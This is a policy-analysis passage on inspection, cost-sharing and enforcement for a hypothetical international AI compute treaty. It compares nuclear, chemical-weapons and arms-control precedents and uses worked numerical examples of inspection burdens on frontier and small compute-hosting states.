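The IAEA may inspect only a small fraction of the facilities a state offers. According to NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, a page last updated in December 2020, nearly 300 American facilities were on the list eligible for inspection. The IAEA had selected about 20 of them since 1980 and was inspecting one, a storage vault at the Savannah River nuclear site. Four other plants submitted accounting data but were not inspected. The United States may also remove a facility from the list whenever it chooses.

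The IAEA does not publish how often it inspects the five nuclear-weapon states, but French and British authorities have released their own figures. In 2024 France received 10 visits, which took 61 person-days, and the United Kingdom received 37 inspections. USIP's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran* counts 426 inspections in 2020 in Iran, which has one power reactor, while France has more than fifty. Iran was then under a special agreement that gave inspectors unusually wide access, so most non-nuclear-weapon states would have had far fewer inspections.

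The five have also signed Additional Protocols, whose terms differ widely. The American protocol allows visits to further locations under conditions similar to those for non-nuclear-weapon states. The French and British protocols allow fewer such visits, and the Chinese and Russian protocols allow none.

The IAEA has a sensible reason to spend little effort on inspecting nuclear-weapon states. They can lawfully keep weapons plants that inspectors never see, so inspecting more of their civilian plants would make the NPT fairer but add little to safety. Fairness and safety conflict less in AI, because inspecting the large commercial data centers in frontier states would serve both. A voluntary offer would be a poor basis for these inspections, because the frontier state could withdraw the site that worried other states.

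### One set of duties for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids all 193 members to have chemical weapons, so it has no privileged class like the nuclear-weapon states. Eight members declared stockpiles, including the United States, Russia and India. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles. The United States finished last, in July 2023 (OPCW, 2025).

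Civilian industry also needs watching, because many ordinary chemicals can be turned into weapons. The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024:

| Type of plant | Inspections | Inspector-days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents, made in small amounts for research or defense | 11 | 229 | 21 |
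| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons, with limited commercial uses | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3: dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other chemical production plants | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |
| All industry inspections | 200 | 2,223 | 11 |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors spend longer at more dangerous plants, whichever country they are in. Members have equal duties, but the number of inspections differs between them. By the deadline, 66 members with relevant chemical activities had submitted declarations for 2025, and six others had reported that they had none (OPCW 2026). An older count in Diplomat Magazine found inspectable plants in just over 80 of the 191 members at the time. More than half of the members therefore have nothing for industry inspectors to visit. This difference is hard to call discrimination, because any of those members would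 come under the same rules if it built a chemical industry.

The convention is less even relative to the size of a country's chemical industry, because the same limit on inspections favors countries with large industries. For Schedule 3 and other chemical plants combined, a country can receive no more than three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such sites could receive four inspections a year, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 could receive 20, or one for every fifty.

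Powerful members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also made exceptions for themselves. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The convention gives members no general right to do either. If the United States insisted on similar exceptions in an AI treaty, other governments would have good reason to demand them too.

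Any member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any place in another member's territory. No member had requested one by the end of 2024. An equal right to demand inspections is worth little if governments are afraid to use it, perhaps because they expect retaliation or worry that inspectors will find nothing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that great powers will accept the same duties as everyone else, but this was easier because the United States and Russia already planned, by the time negotiations ended, to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which they no longer considered very useful. Frontier states still value their AI models.

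### Equal numbers between the United States and Russia

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Ten of these could be short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. The other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed systems. Each country also gave the other flight data from the same number of missile launches, up to five a year.

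Equal numbers of inspections were fair because the two sides' arsenals were about equal. Having equal numbers also gave each side a simple way to enforce the arrangement, since it could respond to a refused inspection by refusing one itself.

Inspections under New START depended on the wider relationship between the United States and Russia. The two countries agreed to halt them during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia complained that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. Washington denied this and tried to restart the visits, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year, but without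 verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never answered the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The United States and China could copy this model for AI, though it would suit them less well. By Epoch AI's estimate, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so with 18 inspections each, the average American chip would be monitored much less closely than the average Chinese chip.

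Equal numbers of inspections would be almost useless to a state with little compute, because it has few sites to open and probably no experts to send to the other side's sites. An international inspectorate such as the OPCW's solves the lack of experts by employing inspectors on behalf of all members.

### A worked example with three states

Suppose an AI treaty has three members. A is a frontier state with 5,000,000 chips in 50 equal sites. B hosts 40,000 chips in two equal sites. C has 800 chips in one site. Each inspected site takes 10 inspector-days a year, close to the OPCW's average of 11 for an industry inspection. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the choice of rule:

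| Rule | Days in A | Days in B | Days in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect only the non-frontier states | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Inspect every site | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| Inspect sites with 10,000 chips or more | 500 | 20 | 0 |
| Spend 0.1 days per 1,000 chips | 500 | 4 | 0.08 |

Inspecting only B and C would be an extreme version of the NPT's arrangement. It would also make no sense as a safety measure, because inspectors would see less than 1 percent of the chips.

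If inspectors visit every site, A receives 94 percent of the inspection (500 of 530 days), so a government in B or C could hardly claim that the treaty was aimed at latecomers. Per chip, though, the order is reversed. A has 0.1 inspector-days per 1,000 chips, B has 0.5, and C has 12.5, which is 125 times A's rate.

A threshold of 10,000 chips removes C's burden and raises A's share to 96 percent. B still receives five times as much inspection per chip as A, because its sites are smaller and every site takes ten days to inspect.

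That flat ten days is only partly realistic. Some tasks, such as traveling to the site and checking its security, take about as long at any site. The number of chips inspectors need to sample also depends little on the site's size. If 5 percent of the chips have had their monitoring disabled, inspectors who examine 100 chips at random have about a 0.6 percent chance of missing them all (0.95<sup>100</sup>), whether the site has 20,000 chips or 100,000.

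But 5 percent of the chips at a site in B is 1,000, while 5 percent at a site in A is 5,000. Since 1,000 altered chips would be only 1 percent of the site in A, inspectors would have to examine about 510 chips there to be as sure of detecting the alteration as they are in B. If a treaty aimed for equal assurance about the number of altered chips rather than their percentage, inspectors would therefore spend more time at A's sites, and B's disadvantage would shrink.

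Making days strictly proportional to chips would remove the disadvantage altogether, but inspections in B and C would be very short. B would receive four days a year, or two per site, which is little time to examine the chips, let alone a year of logs. Yet one of B's sites could complete the forbidden run of 2 million chip-hours from the earlier examples in just over four days (20,000 × 24 = 480,000 chip-hours a day). C would receive 0.08 days, or less than 40 minutes of an eight-hour working day, which is too short for a useful visit.

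Giving each state the same number of visits would be worse still. With 18 a year per state, inspectors would visit C's only site every three weeks, while visits to the average site in A would be nearly three years apart.

The threshold is the easiest of these rules to defend. Under it, inspectors do nearly all their work in the frontier state, monitor B's sites adequately and don't visit C. B's heavier burden per chip is a real drawback, but the treaty can compensate B with money instead of reducing the visits.

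### Military and commercial secrets

A uniform rule would expose frontier states' secrets the most, so their governments would probably demand exemptions. The American safeguards agreement with the IAEA already excludes facilities with direct national security significance, and the government may shield sensitive processes and proprietary information during a visit. The operator must then make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data another way.

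An exemption worded the same for every state can have very unequal effects. If A declared five of its 50 sites off limits, inspectors would still see 90 percent of its chips, but the other 500,000 would be more than twelve times B's entire stock and could complete six forbidden runs in a day. If B exempted one of its two sites, it would withdraw only 20,000 chips, but these would be half of its total, and B might appear to be hiding something. A fairer clause would cap the number of chips any state could exempt and apply some outside check to those chips, such as a limit on the data passing between them.

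To protect commercial secrets, AI researchers mostly propose narrower inspections. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters, and suggests that inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks only for tampering with their remote monitoring, which would not require seeing the company's code. Baker and colleagues leave small projects out of their designs, partly to avoid intruding on them. They warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Their safeguards include requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through the monitoring equipment.

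A newer idea is to record a data center's traffic without reading it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier capture everything that enters or leaves the data center and convert it into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Anyone with the same data can reproduce the code, but nobody can practically recover the data from the code. If the verifier later asks, the operator must show that its declared work matches the stored hashes. A mismatch would suggest undeclared computing. The hashes don't show whether the declared work was permitted, so verifiers would still need a confidential way to examine some of it.

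Methods like this could lighten the burden on small hosts as well as on frontier states, because a recording device requires less attention than a visiting team. Neither these methods nor managed access would remove the fear that the equipment itself could be used for spying.

Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary from September 2026, argues that a country without frontier companies makes a more trustworthy verifier. Inspectors from a frontier state might go easy on their own country's companies or use a visit to study a rival's methods. The commentary proposes that Australia develop expertise in verification, and notes that the country already hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests. It concedes that China would not regard an American ally as neutral. A mixed team from several countries without frontier companies might be acceptable to both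 China and the United States, and would let those countries help inspect the frontier states instead of only being inspected themselves.

### Thresholds that fall every year

A threshold that exempts C today may not exempt it for long, because the treaty has to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a range so wide that its two ends lead to very different treaties.

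Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure and expect the size of the clusters that need monitoring to shrink at the same rate. In the example, a threshold of 10,000 chips would fall to about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. C's site, with 800 chips, would come under inspection after about two years and four months. At the sixtyfold rate, it would come under inspection in under eight months.

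The change could also undo the main advantage of a uniform threshold, which is that inspection falls mainly on the leading states. Suppose the treaty has 100 members like C, each with one site of 800 chips. Once the threshold falls below 800, they receive 1,000 inspector-days a year between them, twice as many as A. The frontier state's share of all inspection drops from 96 percent to about a third (500 of 1,520 days), although it has 98 percent of the chips.

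If the threshold fell, inspections would probably also become more intrusive, because small sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and examines where each method stops working as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Below that size, verifiers would have to rely more on sales records, informants, interviews and searches on suspicion. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections.

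There are large gaps in what is known about where frontier AI chips are and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the data centers housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. It could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

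Researchers propose three responses to falling thresholds, and each would affect compute-poor states differently.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold, and that regulators be able to act quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the compute threshold in the EU's AI law. Quick revision makes sense given the pace of AI progress, but it weakens the claim that states consented to inspection. A government in C might have ratified a treaty that did not subject it to inspection, then find inspectors at its only data center two years later because of a technical decision in which it had no part. The treaty could reduce the surprise by publishing a schedule of expected reductions in the threshold. It could also give small sites a lighter procedure, much as the IAEA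 does for states with little nuclear material.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes frontier AI more efficient, so that the compute threshold for inspection need not keep falling. They argue that without such restrictions ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of average progress. Research limits would spare small hosts many inspections but would restrict research at their universities.

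Koopmanschap and Barten note that so few companies make advanced chips that verifiers could follow each new one from the factory to its destination. If that worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Tracking chips this way is probably the least intrusive option for a compute-poor state, because most of the checking would happen in the countries that manufacture chips. It would give those countries even more control over who gets them.

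### Who pays

Falling thresholds would also raise the cost of inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as more organizations become able to break the rules. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Verification researchers have written far more about how to inspect data centers than about who should pay for the inspections.

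The OPCW and the IAEA cover most inspection costs from members' regular contributions, which depend largely on national wealth. For many years the IAEA also held down what poorer members paid toward safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention also required states that owned chemical weapons to pay for verifying their destruction, unless the OPCW's governing council decided otherwise.

The choice makes a large difference to small states. Suppose the inspectorate in the example visits every site and an inspector-day costs $5,000, an assumed figure. The 530 days would cost $2.65 million a year:

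| How members divide the cost | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $883,000 | $883,000 | $883,000 |
| Each pays for its own inspections | $2.5 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| In proportion to chips | $2.63 million | $21,000 | $420 |

Equal shares look symmetrical, but C would pay more than $1,100 per chip and A 18 cents. If each state paid for its own inspections, C would pay about $63 per chip, B $2.50 and A 50 cents. If the cost were divided by chips, every state would pay 53 cents per chip. Inspectors could then go wherever the risk requires without small hosts paying more per chip because their sites are small.

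Scher and colleagues' draft comes close to this in practice, because its governing council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. Harack and colleagues instead recommend spending on research and policy now, since better methods would reduce both later costs and security worries. That money would also have to come mainly from rich countries.

Contributions to the inspectorate are only part of the expense. In the United States, an NRC employee accompanies IAEA inspectors to facilities the NRC licenses, and the operator must first complete a detailed questionnaire about the site. A state like C would need officials who could do the same work and a law giving inspectors access, all for one small data center. The inspectorate could pay for this too, or let several small states share an office.

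However, if A pays 99 percent of the budget, it can threaten to stop paying. The United States has withheld part of its UN dues several times to press for changes. An AI inspectorate could protect itself by collecting several years' contributions in advance, or by charging a fee on each advanced chip when the manufacturer sells it. At 53 cents per chip per year, a fee covering five years would be under $3 on a chip that costs around $30,000.

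## Who judges compliance and who enforces it

Even when two states are inspected in the same way under the same rules, a committee of governments may condemn one and excuse the other. In the nuclear system, an inspector's evidence goes through several bodies before any state faces a penalty, and the power to decide shifts from one body to the next.

### From evidence to enforcement

Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, sets out the sequence. He had previously run the IAEA's safeguards department.

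| Step | Who decides | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Inspectors and analysts | Which inconsistencies to pursue |
| Report | The Director General | Whether a case gets its own report, and in what words |
| Finding | The Board of Governors | Whether to call a breach non-compliance |
| Referral | The Board of Governors | When to tell the Security Council, and in what tone |
| Enforcement | The UN Security Council | Whether to act, unless a permanent member blocks it |

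Inspectors know the most about a case but cannot condemn a state. They report to the Director General, whom the Board appoints for four years and supervises. The Director General's choice of words has political effects. His reports on Iran in 2003 and Libya in 2004 described a breach of the "obligation to comply" with safeguards, while those on South Korea and Egypt described failures to report. Iran later argued that its referral had no legal basis because inspectors had never concluded that it was in "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replies that the Board referred Libya even though the report on Libya did not contain that word either.

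The Board has the widest discretion. It decides by a simple majority of those voting for or against, and it may decline to make a finding even when the Director General has reported a clear breach. It can also delay the referral that must follow a finding. In November 2003 the Board had a damning report on Iran, but Iran had just promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend enrichment. The Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran non-compliant and until February 2006 to refer it.

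A referral does not always lead to punishment. Libya admitted to a secret weapons program and gave it up, so in March 2004 the Board reported the program to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council welcomed Libya's cooperation, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on it.

### Seats for the most advanced

About 180 states belong to the IAEA, and 35 of them sit on the Board. Under Article VI of the Statute, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has none of those ten, the Board also designates the most advanced state in that region. There are currently 13 designated seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms, and they may not stand again immediately, while designated states can return every year.

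Developing countries objected to this arrangement before the IAEA existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, recounts that in 1956 India's delegate warned of "a colonial situation" if a few industrial countries dominated the Board. India then received a designated seat on the first Board as the most advanced state in South Asia. Brazil and South Africa also had designated seats, so the criterion has never favored only the nuclear-weapon states, but it does favor incumbents. An American delegate acknowledged around 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members", and Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

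The designated members hold 13 of the Board's 35 seats, so they cannot outvote the rest. But they serve long enough to become familiar with the cases, and they have experts who can interpret the technical reports. A small state that joins the Board for two years may depend on a larger one to explain those reports.

Changing the Board has proved almost impossible. In 1999 the General Conference approved an enlargement to 43 seats, which takes effect only after two-thirds of all members accept it. Mayhew's figures show that acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or one a year. But new states kept joining the IAEA, so the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or four every three years. At these rates, the shortfall grows every year.

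Twelve members cannot stand for election because no regional group has admitted them. Kazakhstan was in this position for about three decades until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

### What the veto protects

The Security Council's five permanent members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, and each can block enforcement. In 2006 they agreed to act on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply.

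They disagreed twenty years later, on 17 September 2026, when Russia and China vetoed a proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. The Board had again referred Iran eight days earlier. Eleven of the Council's 15 members voted for the proposal, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026)). Russia argued that the Council's authority over the matter had expired in October 2025. The United States accused Russia and China of suppressing reports about their own activities, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Iran thus benefited from having friends on the Council, as Israel has from American vetoes.

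A veto cannot prevent a debate. Russia and China voted against putting Iran on the agenda at another 2026 meeting, but 11 members outvoted them (United Nations' *Non-proliferation*). Since 2022 the General Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, which can embarrass the government that cast it, though the Assembly cannot override the veto. At the Assembly's meeting on 1 October, China's representative defended his country's vote by citing the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and the two rounds of air strikes (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

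### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

Iran bases its complaint of selective enforcement partly on the Board's lenient treatment of South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005. The Board found neither country non-compliant.

| | South Korea | Egypt | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work | Plutonium separation in the early 1980s, laser enrichment in 2000 | Irradiating and dissolving uranium and thorium, 1990 to 2003 | Centrifuge tests and uranium processing over many years |
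| Material involved | 200 milligrams of enriched uranium; 2.5 kg of depleted uranium for irradiation | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, and fuel rods enriched to 10 percent | About 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 400 kg of uranium dioxide and 30 kg of uranium metal |
| How it came out | Largely through the government's own disclosure | IAEA analysts noticed published papers | Exiles exposed secret sites, and inspectors followed up |
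| Director General's verdict | "Serious concern" | "A matter of concern" | Concealment and breaches |
| Board's response | A summary by its chair, November 2004 | A summary by its chair, 2005 | Non-compliance, 2005; referral, 2006 |

The best argument that the cases differed in kind concerns intent. Goldschmidt accepts that investigators found no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt and no systematic policy of concealment. Iran, by contrast, had hidden a large program for years and bought centrifuge technology on the black market. South Korea's 200 milligrams were also less than a hundred-thousandth of what a bomb would need. The chair's conclusion on South Korea welcomed the country's cooperation (IAEA 2004).

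South Korea's disclosure was not entirely spontaneous, however. The enrichment came to light in August 2004, while South Korea was preparing its first declaration under an Additional Protocol. The plutonium work emerged after the IAEA asked questions, and inspectors had already found traces of plutonium at the site (IAEA 2004). Goldschmidt says some of South Korea's early actions could be read as attempts to hide past failures.

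Egypt's case is harder to dismiss as trivial. Its undeclared uranium tetrafluoride weighed about a sixth as much as Iran's, and some of its unreported experiments were recent. Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations, which Goldschmidt considers a weak excuse. In 2007, inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt, and particles of the same kind had been central to the investigation of Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) criticized the IAEA for not promptly telling the Board about the Egyptian particles.

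Politics affected the South Korean decision too. Condemning South Korea would have been awkward while it was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons, and before the Board had made a finding against Iran, whose violations were far worse. The precedent probably helped Egypt a few months later.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) goes further and argues that the United States dominated the Board and had no better evidence of weapons work in Iran than in South Korea. It cites reports to the CIA of a secret South Korean weapons program in the 1970s. That history weakens the claim that South Korea had always been innocent, but it is weak evidence about experiments a quarter of a century later. Iran's concealment would have been a breach even without proof of weapons work.

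The differences between the cases justify different consequences but not different legal findings, because Libya, South Korea and Egypt had all failed to declare material and activities as their agreements required. Goldschmidt therefore recommended that the Board find South Korea and Egypt non-compliant after the fact, praise South Korea's cooperation, and report both for information only, as it had with Libya. He also wanted the Board to treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless it said otherwise. He thought IAEA officials were unlikely to respond by writing fewer special reports to spare friendly governments, because they would look terrible if a case they had played down turned out to be serious.

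### The same sequence in an AI treaty

The question of enforcement against a permanent member of the UN Security Council has hardly ever come up in the nuclear system, since the nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily. It would come up immediately under an AI treaty. The United States and China would have most of the inspected chips, so many of the findings would probably concern them, and both could veto any Security Council response.

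If inspectors found evidence of the same kind of forbidden training run in Virginia and in Kenya, a board could refer both cases to the Security Council by the same margin. The United States could then veto action on Virginia, but Kenya would need a permanent member to cast a veto for it. The UN Charter requires states to abstain from some votes on disputes they are party to, but not from votes on enforcement. The Executive Council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the same problem.

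Copying the IAEA's criterion for board seats would make this worse. A board of the states "most advanced" in AI would consist of frontier states and their closest competitors, which have the most to gain from a finding against a rival or newcomer.

### Findings that few governments can check

A government accused of misusing uranium can ask its own chemists to repeat a measurement. An AI inspectorate might rely on software to compare power use, network traffic and logs, and flag sites that have probably trained a forbidden model. A state with few experts would struggle to judge whether the software was right. It could ask an AI model to check the analysis, but the strongest models come from the two states that would be inspected most.

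Even when a program is very accurate, most of the sites it flags can be innocent. For example, a program might examine a year of records from 2,000 data centers, two of which are cheating. If it flags 99 percent of cheaters and 1 percent of honest sites, it would probably flag both cheaters and about 20 honest sites (1,998 × 0.01), so about ten out of eleven flagged sites would be innocent. A board member who heard only that the program was "99 percent accurate" could easily conclude that a flagged site was probably cheating.

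If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about one honest site every five years would fail both tests (1,998 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year). Two programs trained on the same data would make some of the same mistakes, so the second test should use another method, such as re-running a sample of the declared work. The treaty should also require inspectors to tell the board how often each method is wrong.

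### Votes and seats

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, gives poorer countries real power over its fund. The fund's executive committee has seven developed and seven developing countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. An AI board could divide its seats and votes the same way between states with a lot of compute and states with little, so that neither group could condemn a member of the other by itself. Decisions would be slower because either group could block them, and more governments would see confidential evidence.

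Seats without votes are a poor substitute for voting seats. In 1962 the IAEA's Board let Ghana and Tunisia take part as observers after African candidates had repeatedly failed to win election to it, and some members called this second-class membership. An AI treaty should also reallocate its seats by a formula every few years, so that a change in who has compute does not require an amendment like the IAEA's, which has been stuck since 1999.

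For urgent inspections, the treaty could require a vote to stop the inspectors instead of a vote to send them. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for challenge inspections. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A frontier state would need 31 votes from other governments to keep inspectors out. The procedure is fast, but nobody has tested it.

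### Inspectors, tools and evidence

Under its Statute, the IAEA puts competence first in hiring, then aims to recruit staff on "as wide a geographical basis as possible". Staff may not take instructions from governments or disclose industrial secrets. An AI inspectorate could follow the same rules, though it would first need to train people from countries with few specialists. Each additional nationality on the staff gives one more government a chance to press an inspector for a rival's secrets. A team of mixed nationalities would help little if engineers from one frontier state had written all the software it used.

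The organization that monitors for nuclear tests shares much more. It sends its members its sensor data and its own analysis, and gives their national centers software to examine the data themselves. Governments then decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Sharing the data this way makes it hard for a few powerful states to monopolize the evidence. But a data center's logs, unlike recordings of earthquakes, might reveal trade secrets such as how a company trains its models.

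An AI inspectorate could publish its methods and error rates, let any member test the software on invented data, and keep real logs confidential. But a government planning to cheat could then practice until the software no longer detected its violations. The inspectorate might therefore let experts from compute-poor states examine some tools on its premises without taking copies.

The accused state should at least have the evidence against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may keep part of any sample, and at least two laboratories must analyze any sample that inspectors send off-site. Inspectors at a data center could leave the host a sealed copy of the records they took, for an independent expert to open if a dispute arose. This would add little delay, but secrets could also leak from the copy.

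### Replies and appeals

A right of reply is easy to grant. In February 2005, the IAEA circulated an Egyptian press statement to its members at Egypt's request (IAEA's *Communication dated 1 February 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005)). The model safeguards agreement also requires the IAEA's Board to give a state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. But a reply may take days or weeks to prepare and could reveal information the state would rather protect. The right also does little for a government that cannot understand the accusation. An AI treaty could pay for independent technical advisers to help such governments, much as the Advisory Centre on WTO Law gives developing countries subsidized legal help in trade disputes.

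Appeals are harder to arrange. The model safeguards agreement lets a state take many disputes to an arbitral tribunal, but not a dispute over a Board finding that the IAEA cannot verify non-diversion. Civil aviation rules go further and let states appeal certain decisions of the UN's aviation agency to the International Court of Justice. In 2018 four Arab states appealed over Qatar's complaint about closed airspace. The Court took two years to rule, and it decided only that the agency could hear the case. Technical review can also be slow. A neutral expert under the Indus Waters Treaty needed about 21 months to settle a dispute between India and Pakistan over a dam.

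By contrast, a site with 20,000 chips could finish the forbidden run from the earlier examples in just over four days. An AI treaty would therefore have to let inspectors pause suspicious work before an appeal. It would then have to give a standing technical panel perhaps two weeks to review the facts. The panel would need to see the confidential evidence, but other treaty members would not. A court could deal with legal questions later.

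Pausing an innocent operator's 20,000 chips for 14 days would waste 6.72 million chip-hours (20,000 × 24 × 14), worth about $13 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. If the inspectorate paused all 20 honest sites that failed the first test, and each was this large, the loss would be nearly $270 million. Waiting for a second test would prevent almost all of these mistaken pauses, but it would also give a real cheater more time.

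Powerful states can also disable an appeals body. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear cases. An AI treaty could let reviewers stay in office until someone replaces them.

### Penalties agreed in advance

The Security Council agreed on an automatic penalty when it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could complain of a serious breach, and earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure, known as snapback, in 2025. The Council rejected a proposal to extend relief (United Nations' *Non-proliferation* (2025)), so in the view of Western governments, at least, the sanctions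 returned.

Snapback was fast and didn't require anyone to put new secret evidence before the Council. But Russia and China resisted restarting the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). After the vetoes in September 2026, the United States was still trying to get the committee a chair. An automatic penalty therefore also needs staff, money and monitors that a veto cannot remove.

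Penalties that work against a frontier state are harder to find. Cutting off chips would hurt Kenya badly but would hurt the United States less, because it controls much of the supply. Releasing the other members from their limits would punish a violator by making AI more dangerous for everyone. The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was more proportionate. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period. An AI treaty could similarly deduct 1.3 million chip-hours from a country's permitted training the next year for every million it used unlawfully.

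Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's deduction by withdrawing. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. A frontier state could leave an AI treaty in the same way, so the treaty would have to apply any deduction during the notice period, while inspectors were still in the country.
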